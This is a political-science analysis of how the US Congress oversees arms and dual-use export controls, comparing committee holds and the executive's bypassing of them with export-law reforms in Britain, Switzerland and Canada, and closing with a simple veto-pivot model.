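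Since then, no resolution has passed even the Senate. In 2020 senators voted 49 to 47 against taking up a resolution to block the sale of F-35 fighters to the UAE. Later attempts to block sales to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey won between 13 and 30 votes.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has forced several votes on arms for Israel. None of his 2024 resolutions won more than 19 votes. In July 2025, 27 senators voted to block rifles for the Israeli police, according to his office's *The Dam Breaks*. Roll Call's *Sanders' effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Senate rejected efforts to block a sale of bulldozers, 40 to 59, and a sale of 12,000 bombs, 36 to 63. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that refusing the weapons would suggest the United States was ready to abandon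 an ally. The 40 votes were roughly double the 2024 high, reached less than two years earlier, but 27 short of overriding a veto.

The bulldozer vote also came more than a year after the administration had approved the sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). A vote that late can record senators' opinions but does little to influence the original decision.

### Committee holds

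The informal review began in February 1976, when the Defense Department promised in a letter to give Congress confidential notice of planned sales. The State Department has run the current version since 2012. It notifies the two foreign affairs committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and question officials about who will use the weapons and why.

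The chair and the senior minority member of each committee can place a hold, an informal objection that usually stops the State Department from sending the formal notice. Members often use holds to get information rather than to reject a sale for good. For example, The Hill's *Meeks says he will greenlight arms sale to Israel* reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, promised to approve a sale once officials had answered his questions. A hold lets one member delay a sale that Congress could block only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

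Khawam argues that congressional holds on arms sales lasted because both branches gained from them. Officials could deal with objections privately, without embarrassing the buyer, and members could influence a sale without a floor vote. The executive also had reason to fear that Congress would tighten the law if officials ignored holds. After the 2019 emergency declaration, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver. A 2021 bill included sections on congressional authorisation of arms sales and on emergency procedures, but it did not become law. The AI OVERWATCH Act applies a similar formal notice period to chip exports but does not provide for holds.

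The State Department's inspectors provide the best evidence that holds delay sales. They found that members of Congress had been holding 15 of the 22 transfers Pompeo approved in 2019, six of them for more than a year. The held transfers included at least $3.8 billion of guided munitions and related items. The delay ended only because Pompeo declared an emergency.

Congressional pressure also helped to end a sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan in 2016, mainly through objections to the financing. The Senate voted 71 to 24 against taking up a resolution to block the sale. But members opposed letting Pakistan pay for the aircraft with American military aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired in May.

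Members can place holds only on sales above the notification thresholds. The inspectors found that the State Department regularly approved smaller transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, including parts for guided munitions of a kind that members had put on hold in larger sales. CNN (2020), which obtained an unredacted copy of the inspectors' report, put the total at 4,221 transfers worth $11.2 billion since January 2017, an average of about $2.7 million each.

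### Going around the holds

In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed a hold without declaring an emergency, formally notifying Congress of about $8 billion of arms for Israel while Meeks was still objecting. The package had been in informal review for longer than the usual 20 days, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025). One of the sales had been there since October, according to JNS's *Administration acts to arm Israel*. The JNS article defended the decision by correctly noting that holds are a custom and not a law. Khawam points out that Congress can legally enforce a hold only by passing a joint resolution.

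The administration has since bypassed Meeks's objections several more times:

- In May 2025 it went ahead with sales to the UAE. Meeks had placed a hold because the UAE supported the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the American government had accused of genocide.
- In January 2026 it gave Meeks an hour's warning before notifying Congress of more than $6 billion of arms for Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026). The sales had been in informal review since the previous autumn, and a congressional aide said the State Department had not answered Meeks's requests.
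- In June 2026 it approved more than $700 million of equipment for Turkey. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress*, Meeks said officials had neither declared an emergency nor given a written reason.

These cases show that a hold by one member of the minority party no longer reliably stops a sale. It is unclear from them whether the administration would override a Republican chairman as readily, since Republicans controlled both chambers throughout. Press reports had already suggested in 2020 that the first Trump administration planned to abandon informal review because of holds on Saudi sales, according to the Arms Control Association.

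### Is the review empty?

Every resolution has failed, which makes the formal review seem like a formality. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* argues convincingly that Congress's formal powers are too weak to stop a determined president and that informal holds were one of its few practical tools. If presidents can also bypass the holds, Congress has very little left with which to block an export.

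The number of blocked sales is a poor measure of Congress's influence, because a president who expects to lose a vote can change the sale, delay it or never propose it. The Congressional Research Service thinks opposition in Congress may have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing some sales.

Presidents made concessions mainly when opponents had a realistic chance of winning. Reagan gave his written commitments in 1981, when a simple majority could stop the sale, and dropped the Stingers in 1986, when more than two-thirds of both chambers had voted against him. Trump faced only 53 opposing votes in the Senate in 2019 and conceded nothing. These cases suggest, but are too few to establish, that presidents respond to the likely result of an override vote. If so, formal review still constrains a president, but only when much of his own party opposes a sale.

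The use of emergency waivers for weapons that did not yet exist also suggests that the review burdens the executive somewhat. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center told Responsible Statecraft that the waivers were meant to avoid scrutiny. An administration that regarded the review as meaningless would have had little reason to avoid a 30-day wait, though it might have wanted to establish that it could ignore Congress, as William Hartung of the Quincy Institute suggested in the same article.

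Holds have clearly delayed sales, sometimes for more than a year, but only while the executive chose to respect them. Anticipation of congressional objections is harder to prove because the informal review is confidential. Investigators could use State Department records to compare each original proposal to the committees with the final sale, and to count the proposals that officials withdrew after an objection.

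The size of sales would provide another test. If officials want to avoid review, an unusual number of sales should fall just below the notification thresholds, which for major defence equipment are $14 million for most buyers and $25 million for close allies. The $2.7 million average for small transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE cannot settle this, because it does not show how many were close to the limit.

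The executive's bypasses of committee holds since 2025 allow a comparison of arms-sale approvals before and after. If holds had been restraining the executive, it should now be approving more of the weapons that committee leaders used to hold up, and approving them faster. The comparison would have to account for the war with Iran, which increased demand for many of the same weapons.

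## What happened when other legislatures rewrote export powers?

Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop an export that the president insists on. In Britain, Canada and Switzerland, a simple majority can change export law because no president can veto the result. The British and Canadian parliaments have not taken back more delegated authority than Congress has, though they should have if the veto were the main thing keeping that authority in place. Switzerland's parliament wrote strict limits on arms exports into law in 2021 and refused to let the government depart from them, but it reversed itself within a few years, and Swiss voters approved the reversal in November 2026.

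### Britain's temporary act

Parliament passed the *Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939* in September 1939, as the Second World War began. It let the Board of Trade, then the government's trade department, prohibit or regulate exports of any goods by whatever provisions "the Board think expedient". The act did not specify what the controls could be used for. It was due to expire when the government formally declared the emergency over, but no government ever did. Ministers therefore kept their powers without having to renew them, unlike American presidents, who had to declare a new emergency each time their export law lapsed.

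Ministers used the act for routine export control in peacetime. The Board of Trade's *Export of Goods (Control) (Consolidation) Order, 1958* (1958) restricted exports to Egypt, Israel and Saudi Arabia, among other places, under the act. Ministers issued another general export order under the same section in December 1989, 50 years after the emergency began.

A year later Parliament removed the expiry clause through the *Import and Export Control Act 1990*, which has one operative sentence and passed unopposed. Defendants in an arms-to-Iraq prosecution later argued that the wartime powers were no longer valid, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in May 1995. The trade minister, Michael Heseltine, told MPs in a written answer that the 1990 act had made the powers permanent (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1995).

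### Arms to Iraq

By then the powers had become part of a scandal over exports to Iraq. In 1985 the government told Parliament that it would not approve new defence orders that could significantly prolong or worsen the war between Iran and Iraq. After the ceasefire in 1988, junior ministers agreed to a looser policy without announcing it. Customs officers then prosecuted three executives of Matrix Churchill, a Coventry machine-tool company, for misleading officials about the purpose of equipment they had sold to Iraq. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted that the government had known the machines could have a military use.

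The government asked a judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. His February 1996 report criticised ministers for misleading Parliament and also criticised the law. According to the Quadripartite Committee's *Review of Export Control Legislation*, Scott objected that the government had "unfettered power to impose whatever export controls it wishes", for any purpose, and wanted a new law "as soon as practicable".

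In a speech to law students, reported in The Independent's *Labour feels the sting of Scott's criticism*, Scott described the post-war history of export powers as both an abuse by the executive and "a failure by Parliament". His main example was the 1990 act. His criticism of Parliament seems fair, because a minister needed MPs' votes to make the powers permanent, and the opposition gave up its best chance to ask for limits in return.

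### What Parliament gained in 2002

The new law took more than six years. The Labour government elected in 1997 published proposals in 1998 and a draft bill in March 2001, and the Export Control Act passed in July 2002. Trade minister Nigel Griffiths said in a written answer (Hansard, 2002) that the bill met Scott's two main demands by restricting the government's power to control exports and letting Parliament scrutinise ministers' orders.

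The act lists the harms that controls may address, such as threats to British security, regional instability, terrorism and human rights abuses. Ministers must publish guidance on how they decide licences and report to Parliament every year. Either chamber can annul most control orders, but neither can amend them, and the House of Commons had not annulled a ministerial order of any kind since 1979. The law was meant to restrain ministers, but Griffiths also pointed out that the bill gave the government important new powers over arms brokers and over technology sent by intangible means such as email.

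Arms-control groups still thought the new act was much better than the 1939 one. In evidence quoted in the Quadripartite Committee's *The Legislative Framework*, one coalition said the old act had essentially made export control the government's responsibility, "full stop". The new act at least stated the purposes of the controls.

Parliament did not gain the right to see licence applications before ministers decided them. In 2000, the four select committees that monitored arms exports had proposed that the government show them the most sensitive applications in confidence, much as the State Department does with committees of Congress. Ministers refused, arguing that advance scrutiny would delay decisions, cost exporters orders and risk leaking confidential business information. They also argued that Parliament should hold ministers to account for their decisions rather than share in making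 them.

The worries about delay and leaks were weak for a small class of sensitive cases. Sweden already consulted a council of politicians from several parties before deciding some licences. The objection about accountability was stronger, because a committee that had cleared a sale would find it awkward to condemn it later.

The committees therefore examined past decisions, often long after the goods had left. The four committees, which covered defence, foreign affairs, international development, and trade and industry, became known together as the Quadripartite Committee. Hansard's record of a November 2003 debate lists their second joint report of that session, on the government's licensing report for 2001. In conclusions published by the UK Parliament, they later judged the 2002 act "a sound legislative basis" but found "gaps and shortcomings", and expected it to need regular review.

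Joint scrutiny depended on four committees agreeing, and in 2016 they could not agree on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, whose aircraft were bombing Yemen. The business and international development committees called for suspending the sales, while the foreign affairs committee wanted the courts to rule on them first. The joint arrangement ended in early 2024. The Business and Trade Committee took over the work and later set up a sub-committee for it.

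Campaigners had more success in court than the committees had in Parliament. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether past Saudi attacks had broken the laws of war. The government stopped granting new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, redid the assessment, and resumed licensing in July 2020. In the United States, ECRA's limits on judicial review would probably block a similar case over a dual-use licence.

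### Switzerland takes an exception out

A council of seven ministers, the Federal Council, governs Switzerland. Parliament elects the ministers for fixed terms and cannot dismiss them, but the council cannot veto laws or count on a majority in parliament. Until 2022 it set the criteria for arms exports by ordinance, which it could change alone. In 2018 it planned to allow some exports to countries with fighting on their own territory. It dropped the plan because it had lost support in parliament's security committees, according to the council's *Federal Council decides not to amend the War Material Ordinance*.

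To stop ministers from trying again, campaigners proposed writing the export criteria into the constitution. They used a popular initiative, a petition that forces a national vote on a constitutional change. Ackermann and Zumofen (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics, report that the campaign collected more than 100,000 signatures in under two months. The initiative qualified in June 2019 with 126,355 signatures.

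In March 2021 the Swiss Federal Council offered a compromise in which Parliament would write the criteria into an ordinary law and the government would keep a power to depart from them in exceptional circumstances. The Swiss government (2021) accepted that it could no longer adjust the criteria itself, and argued that it needed the exception for emergencies.

The upper house removed the exception on 3 June 2021 by 22 votes to 20, because most members thought it would make the new law ineffective. A committee of the lower house then proposed a narrower version that would have applied only to democracies with export controls like Switzerland's. The campaigners said they would go ahead with the national vote if either version passed. On 15 September the lower house rejected the narrower version by 96 votes to 91, so it would have passed if three members had switched sides.

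In the final vote, the Swiss lower house passed the law by 111 to 85. The Swiss Parliament's *Gegen Waffenexporte in Bürgerkriegsländer* (2021) shows that every member of the two main right-wing parties who voted opposed it. The law passed because 27 members of the Centre party joined the left, the Greens and the Green Liberals. Six days later the campaigners withdrew their initiative on condition that the law took effect, which it did on 1 May 2022.

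### Switzerland puts the exception back

Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier. Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, and European customers began to doubt that they could rely on Swiss suppliers in a war. "Our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us," the Centre party's Brigitte Häberli-Koller said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

In 2023 the upper house's security committee proposed adding the exception in the same words parliament had rejected in 2021. Both houses had agreed by 18 December 2023, less than 20 months after the stricter law took effect. Swissinfo reported that opponents called this undemocratic, because the removal of the exception had persuaded the campaigners to withdraw their initiative. The opponents had a point, since the campaigners had given up a vote on the constitution in return for an ordinary law, which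 a later parliament could change by a simple majority.

The government's answer, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes* (2025), was that war in Europe had confirmed its earlier warnings and that the campaigners themselves had once envisaged exceptions for democracies with comparable export controls. The argument about the war is stronger, since the campaigners had refused such an exception in 2021.

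Parliament then went further than the government had asked. In a 2024 government consultation, five of the ten business and defence organisations that replied wanted more than a power to make exceptions. One of their proposals was to exempt a list of partner states from the ban on arming countries at war, and Parliament adopted a similar rule. In December 2025 the lower house approved the bill by 120 votes to 63, with 12 abstentions. The upper house backed the exception by 31 votes to 12, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Kriegsmaterialgesetzes (Aufnahme einer Abweichungskompetenz für den Bundesrat). Änderung* (2025).

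The amendment, printed in the Swiss Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), changes the government's discretion in three ways:

- It can depart from the criteria in exceptional circumstances if Switzerland's foreign or security interests require it. For a single decision, it must tell parliament's security committees within 24 hours. For a general ordinance, the limit is four years with one extension, and an extended ordinance lapses after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to change the criteria.
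- It must approve exports to partner states unless exceptional circumstances and Swiss interests call for refusal.
- It can choose whether to make foreign governments promise not to re-export Swiss arms, and will generally not ask for this promise for parts that go into foreign products.

The rule on partner states removes only the government's discretion to refuse. The government still decides which countries count as partners. In May, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026) that it would add 11 European countries to the list from 1 July, raising the total from 25 to 36. Opponents were preparing for a referendum on the law at the time.

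Under the Swiss constitution, 50,000 signatures can force a referendum on a new law. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the small Protestant party and several campaign groups formed an alliance that collected 58,767 valid ones. *Center-right wants arms exports to unjust regimes and terrorist groups* (2025), published by terre des hommes schweiz, a development charity in the alliance, objected that only the government would be able to stop doubtful exports. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, argued that an arms industry could not survive on domestic orders and that the change would restore ministers' room for manoeuvre.

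On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of Swiss voters approved the amendment, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal, as Keaten (2026) notes in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*. A partner state at war can receive Swiss arms, but the government has said the state must not use them in that war. The government will decide when the amendment takes effect.

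The 2021 law slowed the executive down. Ministers could previously have loosened the criteria with a new ordinance, but under the law the same change took a national referendum and more than three years from the first vote in parliament.

### Canada's exemption for the United States

Canada requires permits for most arms exports but has long exempted most of those to the United States. About half of its defence exports therefore leave without the usual review of human rights risks, according to JURIST's *Canadian MPs reject arms oversight bill* (2026).

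Canada's Parliament passed a partial reform in 2018. The Liberal government wanted to join the international Arms Trade Treaty, and its bill required the foreign minister to refuse an export permit if there was a substantial risk of serious abuses. The House of Commons approved the bill by 167 votes to 126, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-47*. The bill limited the minister's discretion, but the government had requested that limit. It left the exemption for exports to the United States in place.

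Jenny Kwan of the left-wing New Democratic Party tried to end the exemption in Canada's House of Commons in September 2025. The United States had been trying to buy Canadian weapons for Israel, although Canada had banned many direct arms sales there. Her bill, *An Act to amend the Export and Import Permits Act* (2025), would have removed exemptions for particular countries and covered parts as well as finished weapons.

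Conservatives feared the bill could stop exports of Canadian parts for the F-35 fighter and drive defence companies out of the country. The Bloc Québécois supported its aims but doubted it would work, because the Americans could buy elsewhere. Kwan responded by citing two former Liberal ministers, who had argued that the question was whether Canada would assess the risks itself, regardless of how much it trusted the United States. On 11 March 2026 the House rejected the bill by 295 votes to 22, CKOM reported, so it never reached a committee.

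### Delegation without a veto

In Britain, the government's control of the House of Commons helps it block limits on its powers, much as the veto helps the president in Washington. The government normally has a majority and decides which bills get time for debate, so a law limiting its powers rarely passes without its support. When the Commons voted on the Scott report in February 1996, John Major's government won by 320 votes to 319. It left office the next year without replacing the 1939 act.

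Party control can't explain the Canadian result, though. The governing Liberals were still short of a majority in March 2026, so the opposition parties could have passed Kwan's bill without them, but most members didn't want it. The case is extreme because the United States is both Canada's main customer and its closest military partner, and a bill aimed at a less important buyer might have done better. But it shows that a legislature can leave a gap in its own controls even when neither a veto nor a government majority prevents it from closing that gap.

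The Swiss case suggests that a veto still matters once a legislature wants to act. In October 2021 the law got 111 of 196 votes, and overriding a veto by a two-thirds majority would have taken 131. The Federal Council might not have vetoed a law it mostly supported, but it could have threatened to unless parliament restored the exception. The initiative mattered at least as much. It gave members who wanted to avoid a constitutional amendment a reason to refuse the exception, and that reason disappeared when the campaigners withdrew the initiative.

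In 1998, Congress added a satellite export provision that the executive did not want to a bill that it needed. British and Canadian legislators also mostly lack this option, because ministers write the large bills and a majority government can usually defeat an amendment it opposes.

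## Why does Congress usually leave the power where it is?

The president's veto can't be the only reason Congress leaves export power with the executive, because the British and Canadian parliaments left it with ministers even though no president could veto their laws. Scholars and lobbyists have also pointed to the executive's better information and greater speed, members' fear of blame, rivalry between committees, deadlock between exporters and security advocates, and companies' preference for an agency they can lobby. Some of these reasons explain Congress's reluctance to loosen controls much better than its reluctance to tighten them.

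### Does the executive dominate, or does Congress prefer to delegate?

In *The Executive, Congress, and Interest Groups in U.S. Export Control Policy*, the political scientist William Long argues that the president and the executive departments shape export controls more independently of Congress and business than most theories of trade policy allow. He subtitled his 1989 book, *U.S. Export Control Policy*, "Executive Autonomy Versus Congressional Reform".

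Long's best evidence is that the executive continued to dominate export policy even when Congress and business had less reason to defer to the president. In the early Cold War they had good reason to defer, because the Soviet threat seemed acute and exports mattered little to the American economy. After 1969 both reasons weakened, and Congress became more assertive, overriding President Nixon's veto of the War Powers Act. Yet the executive even extended controls designed for the Soviet bloc to human rights, terrorism and nuclear proliferation.

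Long was arguing against Gary Bertsch, who thought export policy had become a contest among many groups with access to decisions. Long's evidence is a good answer to Bertsch on who usually won, but it does not show why. The executive would look equally dominant whether Congress had tried to take the power back and failed, or most members had been content to leave it alone. Congress did some of both, trying to restrain the president in 1985 and, after 2001, letting the export law lapse for 17 years.

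### Information and speed

As Koh and Yoo argued in *Dollar Diplomacy/Dollar Defense* (1992), the executive leads economic security policy mainly because it can act quickly, secretly and with one voice. Congress is often too disorganised to use the power it has, so that power gradually shifts to the president.

The president's speed mattered in October 1995, when Clinton announced looser limits on computer exports. A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs later reviewed the decision, and William Reinsch was still defending it there in September 1998, almost three years after the announcement. He argued that technical progress had made powerful computers hard to control (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998). By April 1999, China had bought or was buying about 400 high-performance computers under the looser rules, according to *Prepared Testimony of Gary Milhollin*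 (1999). Even if Congress tightened the rules for future sales, it could not retrieve those machines.

The executive's advantage in information is less clear. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 policy issues for four years, and their files include interviews with the computer lobbyists then working on export controls. In one *Advocate Summary* (2000), Chris Hanken of Sun Microsystems said officials got their forecasts from the industry. Each company gave a law firm its confidential expectations about computing power and sales over the next six months. The firm combined the figures, and the industry took them to the White House, Commerce and Defense. Hanken said lobbyists gave members of Congress the same information.

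Officials did not always know what other departments were doing. *U.S. Export Controls* (Farkas, 2010), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that the government had no clear, automated picture of what American exporters were sending abroad. One Commerce official refused a licence, and the State Department approved an identical one. He learned of the approval only because the company telephoned him. Officials also did not always share the president's aims. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for a time under President Trump, said in an interview that career staff at Commerce found it hard to switch from promoting exports to restricting them (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech*, 2024).

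Congress still knows less than the agencies. Rhett Dawson, who led a trade group called the Information Technology Industry Council, said in another *Advocate Summary* (2000) that members of Congress knew they had no expertise in computer controls. He exaggerated when he added that the Senate had never held a hearing on the subject. The Governmental Affairs subcommittee had held at least one.

Imports are the hardest case to explain with a theory based on expertise. The president has the same speed and specialists when he negotiates a trade agreement, yet Congress has kept much more control over trade than over export controls. Presidents wanted quick votes on trade agreements, without amendments. In 1984, after *Chadha* ended legislative vetoes, Congress replaced them by letting the main tax committee in either chamber deny an agreement such a vote. In 1980 Congress had even overridden President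 Carter's veto to repeal his oil fees, which had raised petrol prices.

Koh and Yoo attribute Congress's greater involvement in import policy than in export controls to pressure from constituents. Imports threaten particular industries and jobs, and the people affected press Congress to act. Export licensing affects far fewer people. Milhollin calculated that $10.7 billion of goods went through Commerce Department licensing in 1994, less than 0.2 percent of the American economy, and that the department refused licences for only $141 million. He was arguing for stricter controls, and his figures leave out sales for which companies never sought a licence. Even so, they suggest why a typical member would hear much more about imported steel than about a refused licence. Officials' expertise can explain why Congress leaves individual licences to them, but the lack of pressure from constituents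 better explains why it rarely sets the limits itself.

### Avoiding blame

Members of Congress risk blame for voting to allow a sale if the goods end up in a weapon, and for voting to ban it if jobs are lost. If an agency decides, they can criticise the result either way. Koh and Yoo list the wish to avoid blame among the reasons members seldom challenge a president on national security.

The lobbyists found that members of Congress did fear blame. Dawson's group surveyed 40 members and concluded that national security "trumps everything", including the economy and Social Security. Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, who coordinated the industry's Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, said in his own *Advocate Summary* (2000) that members feared few things more than looking soft on defence. Both men had an interest in explaining why their campaign was difficult, but they also had reason to judge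 members accurately because they needed their votes.

Congress's inattention before a crisis also fits the theory. Milhollin told senators that Congress had essentially ignored export licensing for Iraq until Iraq invaded Kuwait. Between 1985 and 1990, the Commerce Department had approved $1.5 billion of sensitive dual-use exports to Iraq, some of which went directly to weapons sites. But members may not have known about the sales, because the licensing was secret.

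A fear of looking soft should make members vote for stricter controls, though. That fear explains why Congress let the president raise the computer threshold without a vote, but not why Congress has so rarely tightened controls against a president's wishes.

Hoydysh thought members' positions depended on which party held the White House. He recalled that under Reagan, Congress had favoured exports more than the administration did, and he expected Democrats to attack a Republican president as Republicans were attacking Clinton. His account fits the 1980s and 1990s but not 2002, when the Republican-led House Armed Services Committee rewrote the export bill that President Bush supported. Its members seem to have cared more about protecting their committee's role than about supporting a president from their own party.

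### Committees with different jobs

The Senate Banking Committee and the House International Relations Committee had authority over dual-use export law, while the Armed Services committees wrote the annual defence bill. Dawson, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that when he raised lost jobs with the current director, the director replied, "Exports is not my problem."

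This division made a general rewrite difficult, because each committee tried to protect the department it oversaw or guard against the danger it worried about. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House Armed Services version of the 2001 bill required departments to agree unanimously on licences, which would have given the Defense Department a veto. During negotiations over S. 1712, the earlier Senate bill, John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reportedly wanted exemptions for jet engine technology, encryption and "future technologies", a category that could have covered almost anything. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 1712, Export Administration Act of 1999* (2000) records that committee's own hearing on the bill.

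The Armed Services committees could also influence export rules without a general law. Hoydysh pointed out that Congress would probably be working on a defence bill at some point during the computer law's 180-day wait, so the committees could add an export provision to a bill that had to pass. He thought they had chosen the period for that reason.

The computer companies wanted to repeal the wait but met too much opposition, so they asked for 60 days instead. They then used the defence bill themselves. Dawson described how they persuaded supporters to put identical wording in the House and Senate versions and to refuse any change. Because the wording matched, the negotiators who reconciled the two versions had no room to bargain over it.

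A determined leader can sometimes overcome these divisions. *The Challenge of American Export Control Law-Making* (Tucker 2007) blames the failure of Senator Enzi's 2001 bill mainly on a lack of leaders with enough power to push it through. That is plausible but hard to separate from the committee problem, since a leader in this field needs power mostly to overrule other committees. Farkas thought in 2010 that the departure of a few important House members had made reform possible. Congress did not pass a new export law for another eight years, so the departure of opponents was evidently not enough.

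### Exporters against security advocates

In January 2018, seven months before ECRA became law, the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that critics had long called the export system too restrictive, not restrictive enough, or both cumbersome and obsolete. If each camp can block the others' bills, the existing law stays in place even though none of them likes it.

In their lobbying study, Baumgartner and colleagues found that stalemate is common in Washington. They drew their 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, giving more weight to the most active organisations. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. They calculated that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. One reason is that a well-funded campaign tends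 to attract well-funded opponents.

The two sides in the export dispute appear to have had unequal funds. *A Clash Over Export Curbs* (Stone, 1999) reported that the computer coalition planned to spend $1.5 million on lobbying in 1999. The opponents Hoydysh listed in the *Unisys Corporation Advocate Summary* (2001) included the House Armed Services Committee and Senator Fred Thompson, but only one outside group, Milhollin's Wisconsin Project. The security side did not need to be large because it had allies who could stop a bill. This fits the study's broader finding that about 40 percent of the leading advocates were themselves government officials.

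When asked whether campaign contributions affected how members responded to his industry, Hoydysh called them "the only thing", although he then mentioned factories and votes in members' districts. The study's figures give little support to the claim that only contributions mattered. Tucker concluded that industry groups had not caused export legislation to fail and had acted as interested partners in writing it.

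Deadlock also can't explain why the surviving arrangement gives the executive so much discretion. It would preserve a strict law just as well, as it helped to preserve the satellite transfer for 14 years. Among the study's 98 issues, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones by the end of the four years, but the Foreign Service Journal (2025) found "only modest refinements" in 75 years of general export statutes. The large changes in export law have mostly come through regulations, which a president can issue while Congress is deadlocked.

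### Why companies like an agency

Companies that expect to do better with officials than with Congress have little reason to want Congress involved. Hoydysh said, "What we want is to get Congress out of these decisions." Hanken said that if the computer thresholds became controversial, Congress could pass a new statute, "and we don't want that to happen". He described part of his work as giving members political cover so that they would leave the administration's decisions alone.

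An agency can also grant a narrow request that would never justify an act of Congress. Eldes, Lee and Osgood studied companies that asked for relief from American tariffs on Chinese goods and found that lobbying for specific relief helped them get it. They argue that large companies benefit most, because officials can grant only a limited number of favours and give priority to jobs and growth. Export licensing is a different process, but companies may have a greater advantage in it. Milhollin complained that secrecy in licensing meant that officers heard only from exporters.

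Drone makers won looser export rules from the first Trump administration without a new law. An international agreement on missile technology set a strong presumption of denial for exports of the largest drones, and an American proposal to amend it had failed. POGO's *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* describes how the administration instead reinterpreted the agreement so that it could decide case by case whether to allow exports of drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

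Even an agency friendly to industry pays attention to Congress. In January 1999 a dozen computer executives asked Commerce Secretary William Daley for looser export controls. According to Stone, Daley told them they first needed a strategy for dealing with the Cox committee's report on technology transfers to China.

The computer companies did, however, support the 2001 Senate bill, which would have made Commerce release widely available goods from controls and, according to the Congressional Research Service, repealed the 1997 computer procedure. Oil companies also wanted a statute, because they did not want their exports to depend on the president. Companies appear to prefer whichever branch will let them sell more, and for dual-use technology since the mid-1990s that has usually been the executive.

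### A small model of the veto

A numerical example shows how much room a president has to set export controls. Suppose the strictness of controls is measured from 0 to 100. The president prefers 20. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues wanting stricter controls as looser ones, prefers 60. The veto pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether a veto is overridden, prefers 45. Each prefers whichever policy is closest to their own number.

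The president moves first by issuing a rule. Congress can then pass a bill to replace it, which the president can veto.

If the president sets the rule's strictness at 45, it survives even though more than half the members want a stricter one. A bill to raise strictness to 60 would win a majority, but the president would veto it. The pivot, the member whose vote decides whether an override succeeds, would vote to sustain the veto because the bill would move policy away from what the pivot wants.

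Congress would replace a rule set at 20. That rule is 25 points from the pivot's preferred policy, while a bill at 60 is only 15 points away, so the pivot and all the stricter members would override the president's veto, and the policy would become 60.

In general, if the president sets a rule $x$ below the pivot's position $v$, the pivot will support any stricter bill up to $2v - x$, which is equally far away on the other side. The median legislator, at $m$, gets as close to 60 as the pivot allows:

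$$\min(m,\; 2v - x) = \min(60,\; 90 - x).$$

| President's rule | Strictest bill the pivot would support | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 |

The president's best choice is therefore 45. The threat of an override keeps him 25 points from the policy he wanted, even if nobody introduces a bill or casts a vote. Someone who counted only the laws Congress passed would wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

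Party loyalty is one reason Congress usually leaves the power where it is. Koh and Yoo wrote that a president is largely free to set policy as long as he keeps "the loyalty of thirty-four senators", which they thought was easy to do. Even in 1987, when the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, 42 senators backed his unsuccessful nomination of Robert Bork to the Supreme Court.

Suppose some members who prefer stricter controls vote with a president of their own party anyway, and this moves the pivot from 45 to 25. The president can now keep policy at 25, but still not at 20, because the pivot would accept a bill at 30. Controls have become 20 points looser even though no member has changed their mind about exports and the median legislator still wants 60.

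The president's preference can change without changing the policy. If he wanted 10 instead of 20, the policy would still be 45 with the original pivot and 25 with the loyal one. PPI, a think tank, warns that a government share of chip revenue could distort licensing decisions. In this model, the revenue share would do so only if it also changed the pivot's vote, or if the president had previously preferred a stricter rule than the pivot's.

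Suppose an act of Congress sets a rule of 60 with no waiver. The president can't loosen it alone. He needs a majority in each chamber, and the median legislator will refuse because 60 is what she wants. His 34 loyal senators are enough to block a bill but not to pass one. Those who want to keep the rule may not need a majority, because 41 senators can usually stop a bill by refusing to end debate.

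If the median legislator later came to prefer 50, Congress could pass a bill at 50 and the president would sign it. If the president's allies controlled the wording, they might get a bill as low as 40, which is as far from 50 as the existing rule is. Either bill would need the median legislator's support, whereas under an executive restriction the president needed only the pivot's support.

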